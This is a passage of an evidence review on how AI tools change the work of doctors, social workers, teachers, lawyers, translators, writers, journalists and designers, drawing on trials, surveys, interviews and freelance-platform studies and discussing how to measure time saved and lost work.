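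*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England, a statutory watchdog for patients, that patients are often the ones who notice mistakes. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because the scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result. Another patient's record included an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Neither complaints to a watchdog nor 17 interviews can show how often this happens, but a study that interviewed only doctors would miss errors in the notes they had signed.

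### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to spend two months using one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or working as usual. The records system logged how long the physicians spent on their notes, and they answered questionnaires about workload and burnout. The table shows the differences from the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

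| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Well-being at work, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.8 (+1.3 to +4.4) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Nabla saved time, but any saving from DAX Copilot was too small for the trial to detect. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect on notes written with a scribe may have been larger than the overall effect. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, a 9.5 per cent saving overall means about 32 per cent on the visits where physicians used it (9.5 ÷ 0.295). Physicians presumably chose visits that suited the tool, so using it in every visit might save less than 32 per cent.

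Physicians in both scribe groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". That was their own impression, so it leaves out errors they didn't notice.

A second trial, by Afshar and others, introduced a scribe to 66 practitioners in stages and in random order. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, the scribe cut documentation time by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Consultant360 quotes the researchers as finding less exhaustion and disengagement but no significant gain in professional fulfilment. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists a third trial, in which physicians used two scribes in turn. That trial also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

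The largest comparison, by Rotenstein and others, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom took up a scribe. It wasn't randomised. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that the adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours relative to the others, and their total time in the records system fell by 13 minutes. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours, 16 minutes is 48 seconds per patient.

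*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments in which human scribes reduced documentation time by 36 per cent. This suggests that the AI scribes in these trials left doctors with a lot of documentation work. Emergency departments differ from ordinary clinics, though, so the comparison doesn't show that human scribes are four times as good as Nabla.

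Reviews of the literature disagree about the size of the saving. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies, most of them methodologically weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimates that documentation time fell by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase.

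### Why relief can exceed the minutes saved

Uncontrolled surveys find much more relief than these savings would suggest. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians at six US health systems before they got a scribe and 30 days afterwards. Among those in clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent, and clinicians reported spending less time on notes after hours. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this was due to the scribe, and 30 days is short enough that the tool's novelty may have affected the answers.

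But the Los Angeles trial had a control group and also found relief without much time saved. Physicians using DAX Copilot saved little or no time, yet their task load fell at least as much as it did for physicians using Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-institution study, thinks the time savings are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

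The interviews offer an explanation. Suppose a doctor spends 90 minutes a day on notes, 60 of them while patients are talking. With an AI scribe, she spends 74 minutes correcting drafts, all between visits. The log shows a saving of 16 minutes, but she also gains an hour a day in which she can listen to patients without writing notes. This account fits the results of simulated primary care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, where the share of a visit spent on documentation fell from 36.3 to 11.2 per cent but visits didn't become significantly shorter.

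The time of day also matters. One of the Californian physicians used to write notes at night after putting her child to sleep, and now only has to edit them. Fifteen minutes of typing at 10 p.m. may burden her more than fifteen minutes at noon, though both would add the same amount to a log of total minutes.

If a doctor says that an AI scribe saves her an hour a day, researchers can check that against a log of her time, but they can't use the log to dispute her report that she feels less exhausted.

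The physicians in the trials knew which group they were in, so some of the relief may still not have come from the scribe's help with the work. Those with a scribe may have felt that their employer was finally doing something about paperwork, and those without one may have been disappointed. Researchers could test this by giving the control group a different kind of help, such as better note templates.

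The relief may also fade if employers fill the saved time with more work. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that in the study of five institutions, weekly visits rose slightly while documentation time fell. A doctor who sees one more patient a day has another conversation to follow and another draft to correct, so interviewers should ask about patient numbers as well as notes.

### Social workers and their records

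Social workers write long records of meetings with families and spend only about 20 per cent of their week face to face with the people they support, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society. The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews, most with social workers who had used AI transcription tools, and some with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities. CASCAIDr (2026) reports that the interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 and involved 17 local authorities.

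Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, presented the results in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents and saved several hours a week. Others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few could work roughly normal office hours for the first time in years. One used the time she saved to message children about their day at school, in addition to the contact her legal duties required.

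The errors resembled those in medicine. One AI-written record included signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the meeting, and the social worker noticed and removed them. Other records had the wrong names, or described the weather and the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting its wording.

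Some social workers skimmed a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system, while others checked every line and saved no time. A council that judges the tool by time saved will rate the first group higher, even though the second group's records are more reliable. Bruff said that councils' evaluations tend to focus on efficiency, and much less on the quality of the records.

No social worker reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like errors in colleagues' records. The Californian physicians made similar remarks about each other. People can't report errors they failed to notice, so their accounts of their own records are probably too favourable.

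Employers described the time savings more favorably. At the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week. He had chosen to start with a team that had many vacancies, where the pressure to save time was probably greatest. The council later trained 1,100 people, but only about 300 use the tool regularly. Morgan insists that staff edit every note and doesn't want to use the saved time to raise caseloads. He plans to repeat a study of how staff spend their hours, which should provide better evidence than the pilot.

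Most social workers told the institute that they could decide how to use the time they saved. One team leader expected this to change, and elsewhere it may already be changing. Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an English council is consulting on removing the equivalent of 22 full-time social care posts while an AI tool takes on administrative work. The tool could free 20 to 30 per cent of social workers' time. If careful checking takes most of that time, the remaining staff will have to check less or work longer. The council also faces a £98 million budget gap, so it might have proposed the cuts even without AI.

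The people whose lives are recorded also care about checking. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England. Each read about an assessment of someone's care needs in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. At the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York said that ratings fell sharply on almost every question when nobody checked. With a check, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers were responding to a written scenario, and people might react differently to being recorded at home.

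### Teachers in one school district

Teachers use AI mostly to prepare work and much less to record what somebody said. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers from a large US school district in spring 2025. The district had adopted MagicSchool AI, a set of AI tools for teachers, but had no formal policy on using AI in class. The district's director of educational technology sent the invitations, so teachers who disliked the tools may have been less likely to answer.

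The teachers used AI to plan lessons, write tests, give feedback and answer emails. One, who described teaching as an 80-hour week, wanted help with the "bureaucratic stuff" so they could teach better in the classroom. Another said AI had reduced her stress "like 80 fold" because it gave her someone to think with when she was exhausted. She clearly felt a great deal of relief, though, as with the doctors, the figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Dangol and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which teachers reported spending the time they saved on individual feedback, lessons adapted to different pupils, and other support.

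On some tasks, checking took up the time that AI saved. A social studies teacher who wrote test questions about graphs had to describe each graph to the AI and then edit the question heavily. The teacher believed that almost no AI could read images, but leading models already could, so the interview is better evidence of what this teacher knew about the tool than of what the tool could do. Another teacher removed names and drawings from pupils' work before pasting it into a chatbot, and sometimes found it easier to grade the work unaided.

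Many teachers insisted on reviewing whatever the AI produced, partly because they answer for factual errors and partly because they wanted it to sound like them. A high school teacher asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" One teacher could tell that her principal was using AI because the tone of his messages had changed. A pupil told a teacher that questions about a video were "weirdly worded" and asked whether ChatGPT had written them. Another pupil called a teacher's use of ChatGPT cheating, and one teacher expected some parents to be very upset if they knew.

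Pupils' use of AI made new work for teachers, who had to decide whether to allow it for each assignment. One science and social studies teacher lets pupils use AI while they are practising a skill, then tests them without it. A special education teacher coaches her fourth-graders, who are about nine or ten, to ask AI for help with wording but not with ideas. Another built a lesson in which pupils tried to tell AI art from human art and then discussed who owned it. One pupil wrote stories with ChatGPT all day and threw a tantrum if anyone blocked it.

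Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark, even teachers who never use AI have work created by their pupils' use of it. An interviewer who asks only how a teacher uses AI would miss this work. In the US district, Dangol and colleagues didn't measure the time teachers saved or the time they spent dealing with pupils' AI use, so it isn't known how the two compare.

### Lawyers and the billable hour

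Rethink Priorities interviewed a corporate lawyer who let a language model suggest regulations before doing his own due diligence. His example shows where AI can save time in law, though a court advocate or a paralegal may work quite differently. A model may quickly suggest a regulation that would have taken an hour to find, and the lawyer can then read the official text. But if the model names three regulations, the lawyer has to repeat much of the original search to find out whether a fourth applies.

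How clients pay affects what lawyers gain from AI, and perhaps what they tell an interviewer. Suppose a contract used to take ten hours, billed at £200 an hour. AI shortens the drafting, but checking adds two hours, so the job now takes six hours and the bill falls from £2,000 to £1,200.

| | Before AI | With AI, billed by the hour | With AI, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's hours | 10 | 6 | 6 |
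| Client pays | £2,000 | £1,200 | £2,000 |
| Firm earns per hour worked | £200 | £200 | £333 |

When AI saves time on work billed by the hour, the client gets the whole saving, and the firm has to find other work to fill the time. Its lawyers then have a reason to say little about the time they save, or to use it for a more thorough review. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the gain and its lawyers can talk about it freely. A researcher who compares the two groups of lawyers without asking how they bill could mistake this difference for a difference in how well they use AI. Time records won't necessarily settle the matter, because law firms also use them to bill clients.

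Lawyers who supervise trainees, like doctors who teach, face the question of whether juniors will still learn the job if AI does the work they used to learn from. If a partner corrects an AI's draft of a contract that a junior would once have written, the firm saves the junior's hours this year but may lack an experienced lawyer in five years. Researchers could study this by asking juniors which documents they drafted themselves last month, and asking people who were juniors before the tool arrived what they drafted in a month at that stage.

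### What people check against, and what the record becomes

Checking takes the most time when workers can verify a draft only by going through all of it. Whether they have to do so depends largely on what they can compare the draft with.

| | What AI mainly drafts | What the worker can check it against | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Notes of visits | Memory, test results and, where it still exists, the recording | Includes asides, leaves out what nobody said |
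| Social workers | Records of meetings | Memory and, for a limited time, the recording | May contain invented statements or a machine's choice of words |
| Teachers | Lessons, tests, feedback | Knowledge of the subject and the pupils | Changes little, except where AI helps with reports |
| Lawyers | Research, contracts | Published law and the client's papers | The document is the product, and the other side reads it too |

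Teachers and lawyers can often check an AI's draft a week later because they can still consult the textbook or statute. Doctors and social workers mostly rely on their memory of a conversation, which taking notes helped them form. If the doctors in Toronto are right that they recall less with an AI scribe, the tool weakens the memory they need to check its drafts. Doctors who correct notes between patients would then do it better than those who wait until evening, even if both spend the same amount of time.

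Keeping the recording would help, but it raises privacy concerns, and some tools delete it within 30 days as standard. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that without the audio, a family court has nothing authoritative to settle a dispute in which, for example, a parent denies making a remark about suicide that appears in a social worker's record. She adds that some parents might falsely claim that an accurate record is wrong, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise.

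Handwritten notes had this weakness too, since an exhausted social worker may misremember a meeting or leave half of it out. Parker accepts that AI records, used responsibly, could be as good as or better than a stretched social worker's own. But a false sentence may now come from a system that fills gaps in poor audio with plausible text, and the social worker who signs the record is still responsible for it.

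The rules don't yet make that responsibility easier. Bruff found that some councils had banned the tools for statutory work while others encouraged them, and that some police forces had banned them from joint meetings. He also said the tools count as regulated medical devices in health care, but six months later Stanciuc reported that the regulator had not classified AI scribes as medical devices.

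Police and prosecutors in England and Wales have stressed the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI for transcription. If health services and councils also kept the audio for a random sample of consenting patients and families, researchers could compare the signed records with what people said. They could then count the errors that remained after two minutes of checking and after an hour, which they can't do with interviews or time logs.

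## What writers, translators, journalists and artists report

Unlike a doctor whose clinic has given her an AI scribe, a freelance copywriter may lose work to an AI tool she has never used, because her clients now use it to write their own product descriptions. Nearly all of the 125 creatives in Anthropic's AI-led interviews said that AI saved them time, but asking about time saved is of little use when someone has too little work.

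### When the change is a missing order

Freelancers may notice AI's effect as fewer commissions, lower rates, or a new kind of order, such as polishing text the client has generated with AI. They rarely learn the client's reason. A client who stops calling may have switched to ChatGPT, run out of money or found a cheaper writer. If that writer charges less because he works with AI, the freelancer has still lost the order because of AI, even though the client never thought about it.

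Two accounts from buyers show how easily a worker could misjudge why a customer left, since a freelancer who lost either customer would probably have blamed the price. Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025), in *AI Rivalry as a Craft*, interviewed the owner of a science publishing house who had replaced all its writers with ChatGPT. The owner complained mostly about missed deadlines and about giving writers "therapy sessions" when they fell behind. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, spoke to a translator at a company that also buys translations from agencies. The company didn't know which freelancers the agencies used, so it couldn't ask for the good ones again. The translator said a language model was at least consistent.

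Researchers should therefore interview clients too. They can also ask freelancers for their invoices, which show when each client stopped ordering and whether the rate changed or the service shifted from writing to editing. They can then ask what each client said around the time of the last order. This won't always reveal why the client stopped ordering, but a freelancer who is asked in general terms whether she has lost work to AI may blame it for every quiet month.

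### Writers who resist AI and writers who adopt it

The publisher was one of 25 US writing professionals whom Varanasi and colleagues interviewed between March and June 2024. The interviewees had almost 18 years of experience on average and included journalists, screenwriters, paralegals and technical writers. The researchers deliberately chose people with different attitudes to AI, and sorted their responses to it into four strategies.

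| | Expanding the job | Trimming the job |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting AI | Making the human author visible, writing with colleagues, learning photography or design | Avoiding clients who ask for AI, doing less research to keep pace |
| Adopting AI | Generating ideas, planning the work around prompts and checks | Handing over background research and dull or difficult tasks |

One screenwriter who resisted AI had once earned $10,000 for a script, but clients now wanted everything fast and offered far less. She did less research and fewer revisions because she feared that clients would otherwise "go with the person who is using AI". A survey that asked only how people use AI would have missed how much it had changed her workflow.

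One marketing agency required its brand writers to generate text with AI first and then edit it. One of the writers found this demeaning and sneaked in a couple of her own paragraphs, even though writing them took longer. Her texts would probably appear in the agency's records as AI drafts with light editing.

The adopters' gains don't always show up as fewer hours of work. A writer working on a government app used to wait four or five days for an expert on zoning rules to reply. She now asks ChatGPT her early questions and sends the expert a draft to correct, so she waits less and the expert's task has changed. A paralegal, however, had to reserve two or three hours at a stretch for ChatGPT. If she stopped halfway and returned days later, she could no longer follow the reasoning behind her prompts.

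### Rivals and collaborators

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, followed up the interviews with a survey of 403 writers on Prolific. They measured how much each writer saw AI as a rival and, separately, as a collaborator. They then divided the writers into four groups, and the largest, with 146 people, scored high on both.

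The table shows how strongly each attitude was associated with what writers reported about their work. A value of 0.31 means that writers who scored one standard deviation higher on the attitude reported productivity 0.31 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for the other attitude, age, sex and education.

| Reported by the writers | AI as rival | AI as collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaping their tasks | 0.22 | 0.48 |
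| Reshaping their dealings with people | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Effort put into keeping up skills | 0.23 | 0.08 (may be chance) |
| Productivity | 0.05 (may be chance) | 0.31 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.01 (may be chance) | 0.19 |

The figures from Varanasi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that collaborating with AI harms writers' long-term skills. They asked how much effort writers now put into their skills but didn't test the skills themselves, and writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported slightly more effort, if anything. Some written comments do describe a loss. One business writer, for example, spent less time learning new skills because AI could do the work. The two attitudes and the background characteristics together explain only 11 per cent of the differences in productivity and 5 per cent of those in satisfaction.

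The survey also can't show whether the attitude or the work changed first. Suppose 100 writers feel neutral about AI in January. By June, half of them have lost a third of their orders and come to see AI as a rival, while the other half have had plenty of work and come to see it as a collaborator. In a June survey, those who see AI as a collaborator will be busier and happier, even though nobody's attitude affected their work. It is equally possible that writers who like AI use it more and therefore finish more. An employer may also influence both, for example if a well-run company encourages AI use and treats its staff well.

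The researchers acknowledge that asking writers only once can't establish cause. Asking the same writers in January and June would let them check whether attitudes in January predict a change in orders by June, or orders in January predict a change in attitude. An employer's new AI policy could still change both, so they would have to ask about that too.

The choice of respondents also limits the results. The researchers invited people who worked full time in writing, and screened them to include enough people with positive views of AI and enough with negative views. The survey therefore probably misses freelancers who no longer get work, and it can't show how common either view is.

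### From translating to correcting

Many translators now receive a new kind of order called post-editing, in which a client or agency pays them to correct a machine's draft. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association to take a survey in late 2025, and 175 completed it. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation towards post-editing.

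Of the 197 people who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI tools, 58 said they were thinking of it. That is 29 per cent of those who answered but only 2 per cent of the members invited, and worried translators may have been more likely to reply. Translators who had already left the association didn't get an invitation. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise students on work placements, nearly half were less willing to do so than before or no longer willing.

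Bowker and Rodrigues also cite a British survey in which post-editing made up an average of 23.5 per cent of translators' work. Those who did more of it considered their pay less fair and their job a worse fit. Post-editing may have caused the dissatisfaction, but translators who can't get better work may also be more likely to accept post-editing jobs.

Freelancers, as well as their clients, bring machine translation into the work. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) received answers from 654 freelancers, who used machine translation in more than half of their work. The share of projects that arrived with a machine draft stayed at 24 per cent from the previous year, but the share of freelancers who used machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58 to 69 per cent. Some of them may have had little choice if lower rates forced them to work faster. Only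 57 per cent said they earned enough from freelancing. ELIS Research warns that such answers reflect the mood of the market as well as the facts.

Clients often pay translators by the word, so a tool that saves time can also reduce their hourly pay. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Translating | Correcting a good draft | Correcting a poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per word | €0.10 | €0.06 | €0.06 |
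| Words per hour | 400 | 800 | 500 |
| Hours for 8,000 words | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Pay for the text | €800 | €480 | €480 |
| Pay per hour | €40 | €48 | €30 |

With the poor draft, the translator saves four hours, but her hourly pay falls by a quarter. Because her rate is 40 per cent lower, she has to work 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6) to earn the same per hour. The good draft raises her hourly pay, but she needs two-thirds more text to keep her total income, and her clients may not have that much. An interviewer who asks only about time saved would record a benefit in both cases.

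Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026 and found that their bargaining power varied widely. A literary translator and a legal translator with long careers could refuse work that didn't meet their standards. A medical translator employed in-house felt pressure to adopt AI and work faster. The legal translator compared drafting with AI to boiling something on a stove: "You can't turn your back to it." Time spent watching for errors is easy to leave out of an estimate.

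### Separating generative AI from machine translation

Translators had to deal with machine translation long before ChatGPT. The economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment fared worse where more people used it. Neural machine translation, which learns from examples and produces much more fluent text than earlier systems, arrived in 2016. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* reports that 77 per cent of freelancers were concerned about price pressure even before ChatGPT came out that November. In a French survey from the same year, 57 per cent refused post-editing because they found it dull or badly paid.

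A translator who blames generative AI for low rates may be describing a decline that began earlier. Suppose her rate fell from €0.12 a word in 2016 to €0.10 in 2022 and €0.08 in 2025. At the earlier pace it would have reached €0.09 by 2025, so the old trend accounts for only one of the two cents she lost after 2022. Generative AI is an obvious candidate for the other, but machine translation also kept improving, and nobody knows whether the old trend would have continued.

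The right baseline for generative AI is also different from the one many translators have in mind. ELIS Research found that people in the industry most often used generative AI in place of machine translation, or for editing and quality control. Suppose a text takes 20 hours to translate by hand, 12 with an older machine draft and 10 with a language model. A translator may say that AI saves her 10 hours, but generative AI saves her only 2 if she would otherwise have used the older system.

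Questions need to distinguish between the two technologies. Bowker and Rodrigues told respondents that "AI-based translation tools" meant both, so their 29 per cent can't be attributed to generative AI. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) cites a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation. More than a third of the translators who responded said they had lost work because of generative AI, and over 40 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. But a translator who loses a client may not know which technology replaced them. It may be easier to ask about services than about technologies, as CBTI-BKVT's *Rates survey 2025* (2025) did by asking Belgian freelancers separately about their income from translation, revision and post-editing.

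Interviewers can also look for tasks that a language model can do but an ordinary machine translation system cannot. One translator interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues asks a language model to make translations shorter, and another finds it better than dictionaries for Sanskrit and other old Indian languages. The older technology is unlikely to have caused changes like these. It is harder to tell which technology produced a draft that appears in a translator's usual software, because that software may now contain a language model.

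Comparing languages could also help show whether generative AI caused a fall in translation orders. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, reports that AI progressed faster than expected over the past year, including in Arabic and Chinese. The institute thinks it is probably no longer accurate to say that AI handles non-European languages badly, at least for a growing number of them. If older systems translated a language poorly and language models translate it well, a sudden fall in orders after 2022 would point more clearly to generative AI than the same fall in translation between English and French. Researchers would still have to check that demand for the language hadn't fallen for other reasons, such as trade or politics.

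### Journalists and their editors

One of the two journalists whom Varanasi and colleagues interviewed used an AI tool that his employer hadn't made, so his editor couldn't see his prompts. He kept an informal log for the editor showing which articles he had written himself and which he had written with AI. The log covered investigations and features, but not press releases or routine events. It would give a researcher a better record than memory, but would omit the work that journalists are probably most willing to hand over to AI.

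The other worked for a local newspaper that competed with websites full of AI-generated articles. He began adding comments from residents and details of local businesses to important stories. He was resisting AI, but it still increased the amount of reporting he did. He believed the additions also helped his articles in Google searches, but he may have had trouble telling whether the additions or the stories themselves were responsible.

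Two people can't represent a profession, and a study of newsrooms would need to ask about each task separately. A reporter might save an hour by having AI transcribe an interview, then spend that hour checking whether a photograph is genuine. If she says only that her day is as long as before, researchers would miss both changes. A newsroom may also allow AI for transcripts but forbid it for drafts. Researchers could ask her to go through her last published story, from the first recording to the editor's approval, to learn where AI affected the work.

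### Designers and their clients

Dowsett (2026), in *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work*, drew on 100 interviews conducted in two phases in the UK design sector. He concludes that generative AI has upended designers' long-standing relationships with clients and partners because creative expertise no longer belongs only to people trained in it. He calls it "creative trespassing" when experts use AI to work in another group's field.

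A marketing manager might, for example, generate ten logos with AI and pay a designer to tidy up one of them. The designer might then generate the text for a brochure instead of hiring a copywriter. In interviews, the designer would report a smaller order and a new skill, while the copywriter would report losing a client. A study that interviews only designers would therefore record the new skill but not the copywriter's lost work.

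Dowsett had also surveyed 209 creative workers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. The more confident they were in their creativity, the less useful they found AI tools, and they were most uncomfortable with AI that generated original work. Creative workers' attitudes therefore already differed before many of them could have lost orders to generative AI. This makes lost orders unlikely to be the whole reason for seeing AI as a rival, a question the survey of writers left open.

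A client who used to book a voice actor for every update of a training video may now ask for a contract that lets it generate the later lines from the first recording. If the client pays for that permission, the actor's income may rise that year and fall in the following ones. Interviewers should ask which rights each client bought, as well as how many sessions it booked.

### Lost orders on freelance platforms

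Platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, have records of demand that no single freelancer can see. Researchers usually compare types of work that AI can do with types it can't, before and after a tool's release. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) uses this difference-in-differences design and finds that demand fell in the job groups most exposed to language models.

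Other studies quantify the change. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Demirci and others on job postings, and *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites a study of Upwork freelancers who offer writing services. *AI and Jobs* (2023) counts jobs that freelancers actually carried out. The table's percentages for this paper assume that its published coefficients, −0.276 and 0.158, are on a log scale, as is usual in such models.

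| Source | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and others | Postings for writing and programming, relative to more manual work | −21% |
| Demirci and others | Postings for image creation | −17% |
| *AI and Jobs* | Completed jobs in business writing | about −24% |
| *AI and Jobs* | Completed jobs in game design and development | about +17% |
| Upwork study | Jobs per writer who still gets work | −4.7% |
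| Upwork study | Monthly income of those writers | −5.1% |

The losses of about 5 per cent and those above 20 per cent don't necessarily conflict. Suppose 50 writers have two jobs each, and clients then cut the total from 100 jobs to 79. If nine writers get nothing, the other 41 average 1.93 jobs each, less than 4 per cent below what they had before. A researcher who studies only writers who still get work will understate the loss, as will one who interviews only the accountants who remain at a firm. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which the number of active freelancers in writing and translation fell after ChatGPT's release, but by less than demand, so competition increased.

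The results for images also depend on which tool's release researchers use as the starting point. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* summarises an early study that found no fall in image-based work after ChatGPT arrived, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT at first produced only text. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites Hui and others, who looked at image generators and found significant losses of work and earnings among freelance artists.

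Surveys that count people who lost work can produce much more dramatic results than these figures without contradicting them. If a third of translators each lost 15 per cent of their work and the rest lost none, the total would fall by only 5 per cent. The Society of Authors survey shows how many translators reported a loss, but not how much they lost. Platform data can't show this either, because many translators work for agencies or for clients they know. *AI and Jobs* doesn't even cover all the translation jobs on the platform it studied, because there were more than the platform allowed the researchers to retrieve.

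Freelancers may also be talking about the market when they say that AI replaces work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, of whom 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand. Those 16 included 13 of the 21 users and three of the nine others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. One graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could make one in 15 minutes at most. "Many are losing their jobs," he said, but he was talking about other people and was still working himself, using AI.

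Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by asking interviewees for permission to see their platform accounts. They could then use the records of bids, jobs and rates to check whether the people who blame AI lost more orders than colleagues whose work is less exposed to it, and whether the losses began before or after the release of the tool they blame. To include people who have since left, researchers should choose interviewees from a list of freelancers active before November 2022.
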